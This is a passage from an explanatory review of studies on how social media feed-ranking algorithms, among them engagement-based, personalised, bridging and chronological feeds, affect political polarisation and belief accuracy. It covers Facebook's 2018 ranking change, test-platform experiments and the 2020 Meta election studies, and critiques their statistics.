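The experiments were based on a theory by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*. In their model, people look for information about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each reader starts with an imperfect estimate, and each article contains another. Both kinds of estimate cluster around the truth. Readers can tell from the headline which side an article is on, but they have to click to find out how extreme it is. Most prefer articles from their own side. Readers highlight an article only if it is close to their own view, and those whose views are further from the middle are more likely to do so.

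If μ is the rate of highlights an article would get at equal visibility, relative to its clicks, its expected popularity is roughly proportional to

1 + ημ

A moderate article with μ = 0.1 and an extreme one with μ = 0.3 are equally popular when η = 0. The extreme article is twice as popular when η = 10 (4 against 2) and almost three times as popular when η = 100 (31 against 11). More popular articles rank higher and get more clicks, so a higher η moves clicks away from the middle. In one simulated example, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and the average distance between the truth and clicked articles from 2.4 to 3.6. Germano and colleagues call this second effect "crowding out the truth".

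The direction of the effect depends on people with extreme views being more active. When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to highlight an article close to their own view, the same increase in η reduced polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3 and the distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7. Most readers were near the middle, so most highlights went to articles there. Rewarding likes and shares could therefore improve a ranking of restaurant reviews and still make a ranking of political news more extreme. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of over 10 million US Facebook users, in which shares of political and other serious news were concentrated at the two ideological ends, but shares of sport and entertainment were not.

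In the theory, personalisation increased polarisation whether or not people with extreme views were more active. It had little effect on how far the articles people read were from the truth, because it mostly replaced one group's clicks on articles far from the truth with the other group's.

The model exaggerates the difference in activity between centrists and readers with more extreme views. With its simplest formula, the probability that a reader is willing to highlight anything is 0% for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation away and 86% for someone two away. Centrists in the experiment said they would highlight at least 30% of the articles they clicked on. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effects on a real platform. The result about truth also depends on the truth being in the middle. If it is far to one side, rewarding highlights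 can bring people closer to it.

Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable. They acknowledge that a platform could respond by personalising more. Since personalisation had the larger effect in the simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues, a tax on highlights alone might leave most of the problem in place.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

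In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". The new ranking gave more weight to shares, comments and reactions, and less to passive clicks. Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said that news people shared and talked about would get "some sort of tailwind". Facebook also reduced the value of interactions between people who were not friends, or were only indirectly connected, by multiplying it by 0.3 to 0.5. In the model, the change raised η. It also resembled an increase in λ, although a person's friends do not necessarily share their politics.

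Germano and colleagues looked for an effect in opinion surveys. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much more a group exposed to a change moved than a less exposed group. If extreme positions became five percentage points more common among Facebook users and one point more common among everyone else, the estimated effect would be four points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

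| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Ipsos, June 2017 to June 2018 | Pew, six surveys from January 2016 to July 2019 |
| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| More exposed group | People who form political opinions using the internet | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who mainly use other sources | Users of other social media |
| Counted as non-moderate | Left, right, extreme left, extreme right | Very liberal, very conservative |
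| Share non-moderate before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated effect of the change | 4.6 points | 7.2 points |

Both estimates come from the versions with the most statistical controls and are statistically significant. In Italy, the two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and the gap between them became significant from the third month after it. One would expect this delay if people's views respond gradually to what they read.

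Germano and colleagues also estimated affective polarisation in Italy, using people's stated chances of voting for each party as a proxy for their warmth towards it. It rose by 0.067 more among people who used the internet to form opinions. They describe this as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation in their table is 0.57, which makes the effect about 0.12 of a standard deviation.

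The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the ranking caused the change. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. About 80% of Italian internet users were on it, but people who get political information online also read news sites and use other platforms. Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the ranking changed, and an election campaign may affect people who follow politics online differently from those who watch television. Germano and colleagues repeated the comparison without January to March and found an effect of 5.0 points. The difference was therefore not confined to the campaign, but the campaign could still have caused a difference that lasted after it.

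The American survey did cover Facebook use, but at irregular intervals. Only three surveys preceded the change, which makes it hard to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel. Before the change, Facebook users were about five points less likely than users of other platforms to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, after adjusting for background. The estimated effect of seven points made them slightly more likely to do so. The same pattern could appear if moderate people left Facebook and nobody changed their mind. When Germano and colleagues left out the surveys from 2016, an election year, and from 2019, the estimate remained at 7.1 points but was no longer statistically significant.

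Neither survey recorded what people saw in their feeds, and Facebook changed the reward for interactions and the weight given to friends at the same time. Even if the update did make people more extreme, the surveys can't show which change was responsible, or whether extreme posts rose in the ranking as the model predicts.

The surveys could pick up effects that pass from one user to another, which an experiment that changes the feeds of a small group can miss. In a popularity ranking, everyone's list depends on everyone else's clicks. If a few thousand people switch to another feed, the posts that reach them still come from a platform where millions of others are rewarding extreme content. Germano and colleagues give this as one possible reason why experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant change in political attitudes. They give the experiments' duration of only three months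 as another. Facebook's 2018 update changed the ranking for everyone at once, so the surveys could capture effects between users, but no randomly chosen group kept the old ranking.

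## Test platforms that measured beliefs before and after a feed

A small test platform can record both what people see in a feed and what they believe afterwards. D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment recorded clicks but did not measure later beliefs, and the surveys of beliefs around Facebook's 2018 update had no record of what people had seen. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, built a test platform with 72 posts and about 1,500 participants. They concluded that a feed personalised for engagement left people's beliefs more divided and less accurate than any of four alternatives did. A later version of the paper with the same title (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

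### Collecting posts and votes

Burton and colleagues chose six claims. Three were opinions: that social media platforms should never remove any content, that all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and that religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts for July 2023, which nobody could check when the study ran in May and June. They were that the S&P 500 share index would end the month lower than it had been in January, that it would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month. Only the forecast of a record-hot July turned out to be true.

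For each claim, the researchers paraphrased 12 real social media posts, six for and six against. In the first wave, 497 US residents upvoted, downvoted or passed on each post. They upvoted posts that agreed with their existing belief 57% of the time and other posts 24% of the time. Posts that a Google classifier scored as more toxic got more votes, upvotes and downvotes combined.

### Five ways to fill a feed

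In the second wave, 995 other people, half liberal and half conservative, rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100, saw a feed of three posts about it, voted on each post and rated their belief again. Each person saw feeds from one of five rankings, with about 200 people per ranking. One ranking picked three of the 12 posts at random. The other four used the votes from the first wave. The table shows how these four would score three invented posts for a liberal participant if 100 liberals and 100 conservatives had voted.

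| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal upvotes / downvotes / passes | 70 / 10 / 20 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| Conservative upvotes / downvotes / passes | 15 / 65 / 20 | 42 / 18 / 40 | 75 / 5 / 20 |
| Engagement: all upvotes + all downvotes | 160 | 120 | 130 |
| Personalised engagement: liberal upvotes | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Bridging: smaller upvote count ÷ larger | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
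| Intelligence-based: conservative upvotes + liberal passes | 35 | 82 | 125 |

Both engagement rankings put post A first, bridging puts post B first, and intelligence-based ranking puts post C first. A conservative would get the same engagement and bridging feeds, but the other two rankings would swap the roles of the two sides.

**Bridging-based ranking** promotes posts that people on opposing sides both like. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, work on a similar principle. The version in this experiment ranks posts by how evenly the two sides upvoted them, regardless of the total, so a post with five upvotes from each side outranks one with 80 and 90. About 60% of the first wave called themselves liberal, so if the ranking used raw counts, conservatives were about 1.5 times as likely as liberals to have upvoted a post with equal upvotes from each side. A post that liberals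 and conservatives like equally may still divide people along other lines, such as age.

**Intelligence-based ranking** is designed to increase accuracy rather than agreement. If half of a group guesses too high and the other half too low, the group's average can still be right, but a feed that moves everyone to the same wrong guess makes the average wrong too. The ranking therefore shows people posts that the other side values and their own side neglects, since some may contain "inconvenient facts".

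### Consensus and accuracy

For each ranking, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 random groups of 100 participants and calculated how much each group's beliefs had changed. On the opinion topics, they counted a fall in the variance of beliefs as more consensus. On the forecasts, they scored the true outcome as 0 or 100 and measured both the squared error of the group's average forecast (the collective error) and the average of the members' squared errors (the individual error). Suppose the outcome is 100 and two people forecast 60 and 100. Their average is 80, so the collective error is 20² = 400, while the individual error is (40² + 0²)/2 = 800. The difference between the two errors always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 400. A feed that increases the variance therefore makes individuals less accurate on average, unless the group's average forecast improves enough to offset this.

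The results are probabilities of superiority. A figure of 65% means that a randomly chosen group from one ranking did better than a randomly chosen group from the other 65% of the time, and 50% means no difference. Each figure is an average over three topics.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: collective accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
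| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Burton and colleagues registered three hypotheses before the experiment: bridging would produce the most consensus, and intelligence-based ranking would produce the most accurate groups and the most accurate individuals. They would count a hypothesis as supported if the ranking scored above 51% against all four others, and as partially supported if it did so against at least one. All three hypotheses were partially supported. On consensus, bridging beat only the personalised feed, and even random posts brought people closer together than bridging did.

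Intelligence-based ranking did clearly worse on accuracy than plain engagement ranking, although participants rated the plain engagement feed as the least civil and most emotional of the five. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based algorithm improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but this is true only of personalised engagement ranking. Plain engagement ranking may have been lucky, because it showed everyone the same nine posts about the three forecasts, and most of them may have happened to argue for what later occurred.

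The personalised feed got the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes, and participants found its posts more insightful than those in any other feed. But Burton and colleagues report that it did worst on consensus and on both kinds of accuracy. The accuracy result is less clear than the consensus result, because intelligence-based ranking beat random posts by more than it beat the personalised feed. Averaging over three topics can produce such inconsistencies, especially when the effects are "highly topic-specific", as they were here.

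People can agree on an extreme position, as happened in some of Banisch and Shamon's simulations, so more consensus does not necessarily mean less extreme beliefs.

### How much could be chance

Burton and colleagues give no p-values for consensus and accuracy because, as with repeated runs of a simulation, drawing enough groups would make any difference significant. The percentages still have a large margin of error. Each ranking had only about 200 people, so two groups of 100 drawn from them share about half of their members and differ less than two groups of new people would.

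If two rankings had exactly the same effect, the figure for a single topic would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. By a rough calculation, the average over three topics would then be 65% or higher about one time in five, and 80% or higher about one time in 28. Bridging's advantage over the personalised feed is therefore weak evidence that their effects differ. The 80% for intelligence-based ranking over random posts is stronger evidence, but it is the highest of 12 comparisons.

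Partial support is also likely by chance. If all five rankings had the same effect, any one of them would still beat at least one other about four times in five, failing only when it came last.

The effects on individuals were small as well, about 0.08 standard deviations. Burton and colleagues convert the 80% into a Cohen's d of 1.20, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call very large. But those are standard deviations of group averages, which vary about 14 times less than individuals do.

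### When the researchers choose the side

A personalised feed can show more arguments for the user's side, and it can pick the arguments that this user will find convincing. Kelm, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *How algorithmically curated online environments influence users' political polarization*, tested the two separately. In late 2020, 843 people in Germany took part in two experiments, one about banning plastic packaging for fresh food and one about banning genetically modified crops. In each, they read six arguments that either all supported their side or all opposed it. Either a random draw or an algorithm chose the arguments from that side. The algorithm found the people whose opinions and argument ratings were most like the participant's, and used their ratings to predict which arguments the participant would find convincing.

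Afterwards, participants rated the ban on a seven-point scale. Kelm and colleagues scored attitude polarisation as the distance from the midpoint towards the person's original side, so a negative score meant someone had changed sides. For affective polarisation, they compared participants' ratings of how well positive and negative traits described supporters and opponents of the ban.

| | Packaging: attitude | Packaging: affective | Modified crops: attitude | Modified crops: affective |
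|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded arguments | 1.68 | 2.11 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| Opposing arguments | 1.35 | 1.53 | 0.94 | 1.22 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for attitudes to modified crops. They amount to about 0.2 standard deviations or less.

The algorithm added little. It made no detectable difference on packaging, and on modified crops it raised attitude polarisation from 0.90 to 1.15. The increase was about the same whether the arguments were like-minded or opposing, and it is hard to see why more convincing opposing arguments would strengthen someone's original view. Kelm and colleagues tested the effect of selection four times, and there is about a one in ten chance that four tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance alone.

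The experiments cannot show whether like-minded arguments made people more extreme or opposing ones made them more moderate, because no group read about an unrelated topic and nobody had rated the ban on the seven-point scale beforehand. A British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2024), described in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), provides some evidence that like-minded arguments make people more extreme. People discussed immigration policy over Zoom, and both opinion extremity and affective polarisation rose after discussions in like-minded groups. But reading other people's views can also moderate beliefs. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments from peers on each of three topics and on average moved slightly towards more balanced positions.

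#### Why the two studies are compatible

Burton and colleagues found the most division under a personalised algorithm, while Kelm and colleagues found that algorithmic selection hardly mattered. However, the two algorithms controlled different things. Burton's algorithm chose the three posts in each feed from six on each side of a claim, so it determined how many agreed with the reader. In Kelm's experiments, the researchers fixed this in advance, and the algorithm could only replace an argument with a more convincing one for the same side. The effect of favouring agreeable items therefore appears in Kelm's comparison of like-minded and opposing arguments, not in the comparison of algorithmic and random selection.

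Kelm's experiments were also too small to detect the extra effect expected from more convincing arguments. In the packaging experiment, participants found 4.65 of six randomly chosen like-minded arguments convincing, and 2.03 of six opposing ones. If each convincing argument counts as one step for or against, replacing the opposing arguments with like-minded ones changes the balance by 6.68 steps. That replacement changed attitudes by 0.33 points. The algorithm raised the number of convincing like-minded arguments to 5.18, which adds about half a step and should change attitudes by less than 0.03 points. The margin of error for that comparison was about 0.3.

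A real feed would also have a smaller effect than Kelm's like-minded arguments, because few feeds are completely one-sided. If the effect is proportional to the share of agreeable items, raising that share from 50% to 70% would shift attitudes by about 0.07 points on a seven-point scale in one sitting. The long-term effect depends on whether such shifts add up.

### Randomised recommendations

In the mathematical model of a news aggregator, more random selection made opinions milder. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) tested random selection on 163 people in the United States. In each of five rounds, participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change from 0 to 6 and explained their rating. They then read three other people's answers and could change their own. Finally, they chose three people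 to follow from a list of six.

In the similar group, the first three peers had given ratings similar to the participant's. After that, participants saw the people they had followed, and the platform recommended others with similar views. In the randomised group, only one of the three peers was someone the participant had followed. The other two and the new recommendations were chosen at random.

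Participants changed their rating 23% of the time in the similar group and 27% in the randomised group. The difference was not statistically significant. Its margin of error was about six percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a negligible effect to a rise of ten points. In both groups, people who changed their rating tended to move towards their peers. Participants did not always notice that their rating had changed. In the similar group, they said they had not changed their mind 84% of the time, but kept the same rating only 77% of the time.

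Random recommendations had a clearer effect on whom people followed. Participants who received them followed people whose ratings were on average 1.55 points from their own, compared with 1.20 in the similar group. But the people recommended to them were about 0.6 points further away than those recommended to the similar group, so participants' choices removed over two-fifths of the extra distance.

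The University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* describes users as becoming "more open to differing views" when algorithms include more randomness. This fairly describes whom they followed, but the experiment did not show that their beliefs became more flexible. More flexible beliefs are also not necessarily more moderate, since someone who moves from 5 to 6 on this scale has changed their mind and become more extreme.

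### Three posts in one sitting

On a test platform, researchers know which items were available, what each person saw and what each person believed before and after. Burton and colleagues point out that researchers can also keep the treatment and control groups apart, whereas in a field experiment, people in the control group may see posts that reach them through friends in the treatment group. Test platforms are therefore a good way to find out whether a different selection of items can change beliefs at all.

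Measuring beliefs before and after a short feed is a poor way to find out what happens after months of exposure. Suppose someone at 60 on a 100-point scale keeps reading posts at 80. If they average, moving a tenth of the way towards each post, they reach 65.4 after three posts. If each post instead adds two points, they reach 66. That difference is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. After 20 posts, the averaging reader is at 77.6 and the adding reader is at 100.

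Adding more sittings with the same posts would not have helped much. Each side of a claim had only six posts, so a completely agreeable feed would have run out after two sittings. In Deffuant and colleagues' model, readers became extreme because they kept receiving new arguments, and a small fixed stock of arguments kept them more moderate.

Burton and colleagues also measured beliefs for the second time straight after the feed. In Keijzer and colleagues' Dutch experiments, the effect of moral language had disappeared a week later, so an immediate change may not last. The participants also had to look at the posts, whereas on a real platform they could have scrolled past.

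None of these experiments tested the whole feedback loop. The votes in Burton's second wave did not affect later feeds. Proma and colleagues came closer, because people's choices in the similar group determined whose answers they read next. But every round had a new statement, so the experiment could not follow one belief through several rounds. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, says the team deliberately started with highly simplified algorithms.

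Researchers have since built feeds from live posts. Around the 2024 US presidential election, Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three custom feeds. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. Kellogg Insight reports that users of the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much the two parties dislike each other. However, someone can hold that belief about other people without changing their own position on any issue. Other teams have moved from fixed test feeds to re-ranking people's own feeds on live platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) surveyed its participants up to three times, with the last survey in January 2025.

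## Facebook in 2020: fewer like-minded posts, no measured change in attitudes

For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook showed thousands of users fewer posts from their own political side, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment took place in people's own feeds and lasted much longer than a single session on a test platform. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. It was one of several experiments that university researchers ran that year with Meta, Facebook's owner.

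### What counted as like-minded

The researchers used Facebook's software to identify posts from a user's own side. The software estimates each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score is the average score of the people who follow it or share its posts, and a group's score is the average score of its members. Users above 0.5 counted as conservative and everyone else as liberal. Friends, pages and groups counted as conservative only at 0.6 or above, and as liberal only at 0.4 or below. For a conservative user, a page at 0.65 is therefore like-minded, one at 0.35 is cross-cutting and one at 0.55 is neither.

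Because this method classifies sources rather than individual posts, a holiday photo from a conservative friend counts as like-minded content for a conservative user, even though it contains no argument.

In the three months before the experiment, the median American user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources, and a slightly larger share of users got less than 25%. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. These figures cover all of Facebook's adult users in the United States, about 231 million accounts.

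These figures do not show that the feed favoured agreeable posts, because Nyhan and colleagues did not compare the feeds with the posts that were available. People's choice of friends and pages could account for the whole 50.4%. Another team in the project studied news links and concluded that Facebook's ranking increased ideological segregation. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputes this and argues that the evidence points to no overall increase in partisan segregation.

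### Three months with fewer like-minded posts

Facebook recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds, and 23,377 completed at least one survey after the election. From 24 September to 23 December, it lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for a random half of the participants. The researchers chose the strongest reduction that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

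| Average feed during the experiment | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen per day | 267 | 255 |
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The share of posts from like-minded sources in treated users' feeds fell by about a third, and posts from cross-cutting sources replaced less than half of that drop. Treated users still saw more from their own side than from the other.

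Participants shown fewer like-minded posts also partly compensated for the change. They were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to cross-cutting ones. Ranking models learn from such reactions, so the feeds would probably have drifted back towards like-minded posts if the experiment had not kept limiting their number.

The researchers surveyed political attitudes twice before the treatment and up to three times during it. They had registered eight main outcomes in advance, including ideological extremity, affective polarisation, positions on issues and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, 0.056, suggested that people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology more consistently when they saw fewer like-minded posts, but it was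 not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight outcomes. If the gap in warmth towards the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.12 would be 3.6 points and 0.03 would be 0.9.

None of the 272 estimates for subgroups of users was statistically significant either, including those for people with strong views and for people who had previously seen a lot of like-minded content.

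Such small effects are roughly what one would expect from the German experiments by Kelm and colleagues, in which replacing six opposing arguments with six like-minded ones shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations at most. On Facebook, the lead of like-minded sources over cross-cutting ones fell from 33 percentage points to 8. This 25-point drop is about an eighth of the distance between a wholly like-minded feed and a wholly opposing one, so if the effect scales in proportion, it would be about 0.025 standard deviations.

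The result is more informative about whether small effects build up. Treated users saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, or over 4,600 in three months. If 7% of these were political, treated users saw over 300 fewer like-minded political posts. An effect that grew noticeably with each such post should have been visible by December.

### A chronological feed and other changes

In a companion experiment over the same months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that users then spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The ranked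 feed had therefore been showing them less from these friends and sources, which is some evidence of selection.

Political attitudes again did not measurably change. But this result is harder to interpret than the one for like-minded sources, because the chronological feed changed many things at once. More political content might have made people more extreme, while less incivility and less time on Facebook might have made them less extreme.

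Two other experiments in the project each removed one kind of content entirely. One took reshared posts out of the feeds of some 23,000 Facebook users for three months. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), this greatly reduced the political news people saw and reduced their clicks on partisan news, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also reports no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout after six weeks without political advertisements.

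### Levy's offer of opposing outlets

An earlier Facebook experiment did slightly change how people felt about the other party. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey, a random third saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*. Another third saw buttons for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the rest saw none. Facebook's ranking then determined which of the outlets' posts subscribers saw, and they could ignore the posts or unsubscribe.

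About half of the people who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, and they read what they had subscribed to. Among participants who let a browser extension record their activity, an offer of opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, though only from 1.7 visits to about 3.

About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. The gap between how warmly they felt toward each party was 0.58 points smaller, on a scale of 0 to 100, among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered agreeable ones. Levy estimates the difference at 0.96 points for those who subscribed. On a broader index of five questions about the parties, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations for the offer and 0.06 for subscribing. By comparison, the warmth gap among Americans grew by 4 to 11 points from 1996 to 2016, depending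 on the survey sample.

Levy found no significant change in political opinions. On an index of twenty questions about current issues and politicians, people offered conservative outlets and people offered liberal ones differed by only 0.005 standard deviations. The small difference could hide opposite effects if some people moved towards the outlets' views and others moved away, but Levy found no sign of movement away. In a 2018 Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, people did move away from opposing views after the researchers paid them to follow accounts that retweeted those views. Levy suggests that the results may differ because people in his experiment could choose whether to subscribe to an outlet, and people who would get angry at an outlet don't usually subscribe to it.

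Levy's preferred explanation for why feelings changed but opinions did not is that people learned some of the other party's arguments and understood its positions better, but did not find the arguments important enough to change their own positions.

Nyhan and colleagues found no change in feelings, but their result is closer to Levy's than it sounds. Levy's offer had an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues' estimate for affective polarisation was no more than 0.03 standard deviations from zero. The posts Levy added also differed in kind, since all of them came from news outlets, whereas most of the posts that changed in 2020 were not about politics.

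#### What the ranking did with the subscriptions

In the first two weeks, people with an offer of agreeable outlets saw 64 more posts from them than the control group did. For opposing outlets, the increase was only 31. Levy explained the difference by treating the number of posts as a product:

posts seen = outlets subscribed to × share of the feed per subscribed outlet × total posts viewed

People subscribed to fewer opposing outlets than agreeable ones, and there is weaker evidence that they also used Facebook less after being offered opposing outlets. The largest factor was that people saw fewer posts from the opposing outlets they subscribed to than from the agreeable ones, which depends on the ranking. In the American Economic Association's example, a liberal who subscribes to MSNBC will see more posts from MSNBC than a liberal who subscribes to Fox News will see from Fox.

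This bias towards agreeable items is relative to the outlets people subscribe to, which were determined by a random offer, so Levy's experiment is unusually direct evidence that a real platform over-selects agreeable items. Levy points out that the bias still reflects users' own behaviour. It also grew slightly over time, as one would expect if users' clicks influenced what the feed selected next.

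However, Levy found no such bias in the control group, whose feeds were no more agreeable than the outlets they had chosen themselves. People who seek out an opposing outlet may be unusually interested in it, which would make the ranking less likely to hide its posts.

The effect on feelings also appears modest. Levy calculated that if people's Facebook feeds had contained the same share of opposing news as the sites they visited by other routes, the warmth gap would have been only 0.24 to 0.62 points smaller. A perfectly balanced feed would have reduced the gap by almost 4 points, but most people's news from other sources isn't balanced either.

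### A late start in an election year

By 2020 many participants had used Facebook for years. As Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes, the Meta studies could not show whether earlier exposure to ranked feeds had already shaped their views, and switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects.

The strength of this objection depends on how people process what they read. In the worked example of Rossi and colleagues' news aggregator, each new article reduces the weight of everything before it by a fifth, so an old feed has almost no effect after 20 articles. Three months would be plenty of time to see a change. In Deffuant and colleagues' model, readers keep every argument they have accepted, and a milder feed would come too late for those who already reject almost everything from the other side. The 2020 results are therefore evidence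 against strong influence combined with quick forgetting, but they provide little evidence about beliefs that people built up over many years.

Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure cumulative effects. They found no difference in the treatment's effect by age or by time on Facebook, as they might have if long exposure had made people's attitudes harder to change. This gives their results some support, but few people who joined Facebook in 2020 can have been new to political media in general.

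They also acknowledge that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarises, but for ethical reasons they tested only a reduction. Levy's experiment provides some evidence on an increase, because it offered one group extra agreeable outlets. Over two weeks, the offer raised the number of posts people saw from those outlets from about 23 to 87. Yet most of the difference in feelings came from the group offered opposing outlets, and the extra agreeable posts seem to have had little effect. Levy treats this comparison with caution because it relies on the control group, whose members were more likely to complete the second survey.

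The election may also help explain why attitudes didn't change. People hear about politics from many sources in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions may be especially difficult to change then. Levy also found no change in opinions in the spring of 2018, when there was no presidential race, so the campaign can't be the whole explanation. But both experiments took place during Donald Trump's first presidency, and Levy notes that the president's approval ratings were exceptionally stable.

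The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 study, because Meta and the political situation have changed, and that without repetition there is no good way to tell whether its results apply to other times. His argument is a good reason not to treat the results as a measurement of Facebook in 2026, though it seems too strong if it means that the study taught us nothing.

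### Meta's temporary ranking changes

During the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that these changes distorted the comparison with the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021, which suggests that part of the ranked feed's advantage was temporary.

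The election was on 3 November, so the measures could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days and had no effect on the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election misinformation may have affected the 24% figure.

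Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful version of Facebook's ranking. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have had a larger effect on attitudes. This objection is weaker against the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had a ranked feed and the difference in their exposure to those sources stayed fairly stable apart from a two-day technical fault. Still, if the measures had already removed the most inflammatory posts, the treatment had milder material left to reduce.

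Guess and colleagues wrote that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to the Australian research centre ADM+S, Meta responded that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* states that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes. Both statements can be true, in which case readers in 2023 lacked information they needed to interpret the comparison. Meta reversed the changes in March 2021.

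### Meta's part in the research

Meta employees co-wrote the 2020 studies, and Meta supplied the data and made the changes to the feeds. The academics registered the analyses in advance, took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta influenced which questions they could ask. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, a researcher who had assessed the partnership's independence says that Meta did not let the team explore ideas that would have required new engineering.

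The two sides were still arguing about this in late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how the researchers coded their variables, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. In their reply, the critics object to academics relying on platforms' own classifiers, which outsiders cannot easily check.

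In the like-minded experiment, Facebook's software decided which sources were like-minded. If it often misjudged them, the real reduction in like-minded posts was smaller than a third, and any effect on attitudes would be harder to detect. But misclassification could not have hidden a large effect of the change users actually experienced, because attitudes were measured with surveys. Other researchers can apply for access to the data and check the analyses, but they can't run the experiment that Meta didn't allow.

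### Effects on what people post

A ranked feed can also influence the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people learn what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. The argument is about misinformation, but it also applies to extreme political posts. If hostile posts get more reactions, page owners have a reason to write more of them.

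Like the effects between readers that Germano and colleagues described, this doesn't show up in experiments that randomise individual users. If ranking had led page owners to make 60% of their political posts hostile, instead of 50%, both the treatment and control groups would have seen posts from that more hostile supply. The treatment group in the like-minded experiment also contained only about one in 20,000 of Facebook's American users. A page with 100,000 followers would have had about five followers in the treatment group, too few for its owner to notice any change in reactions.

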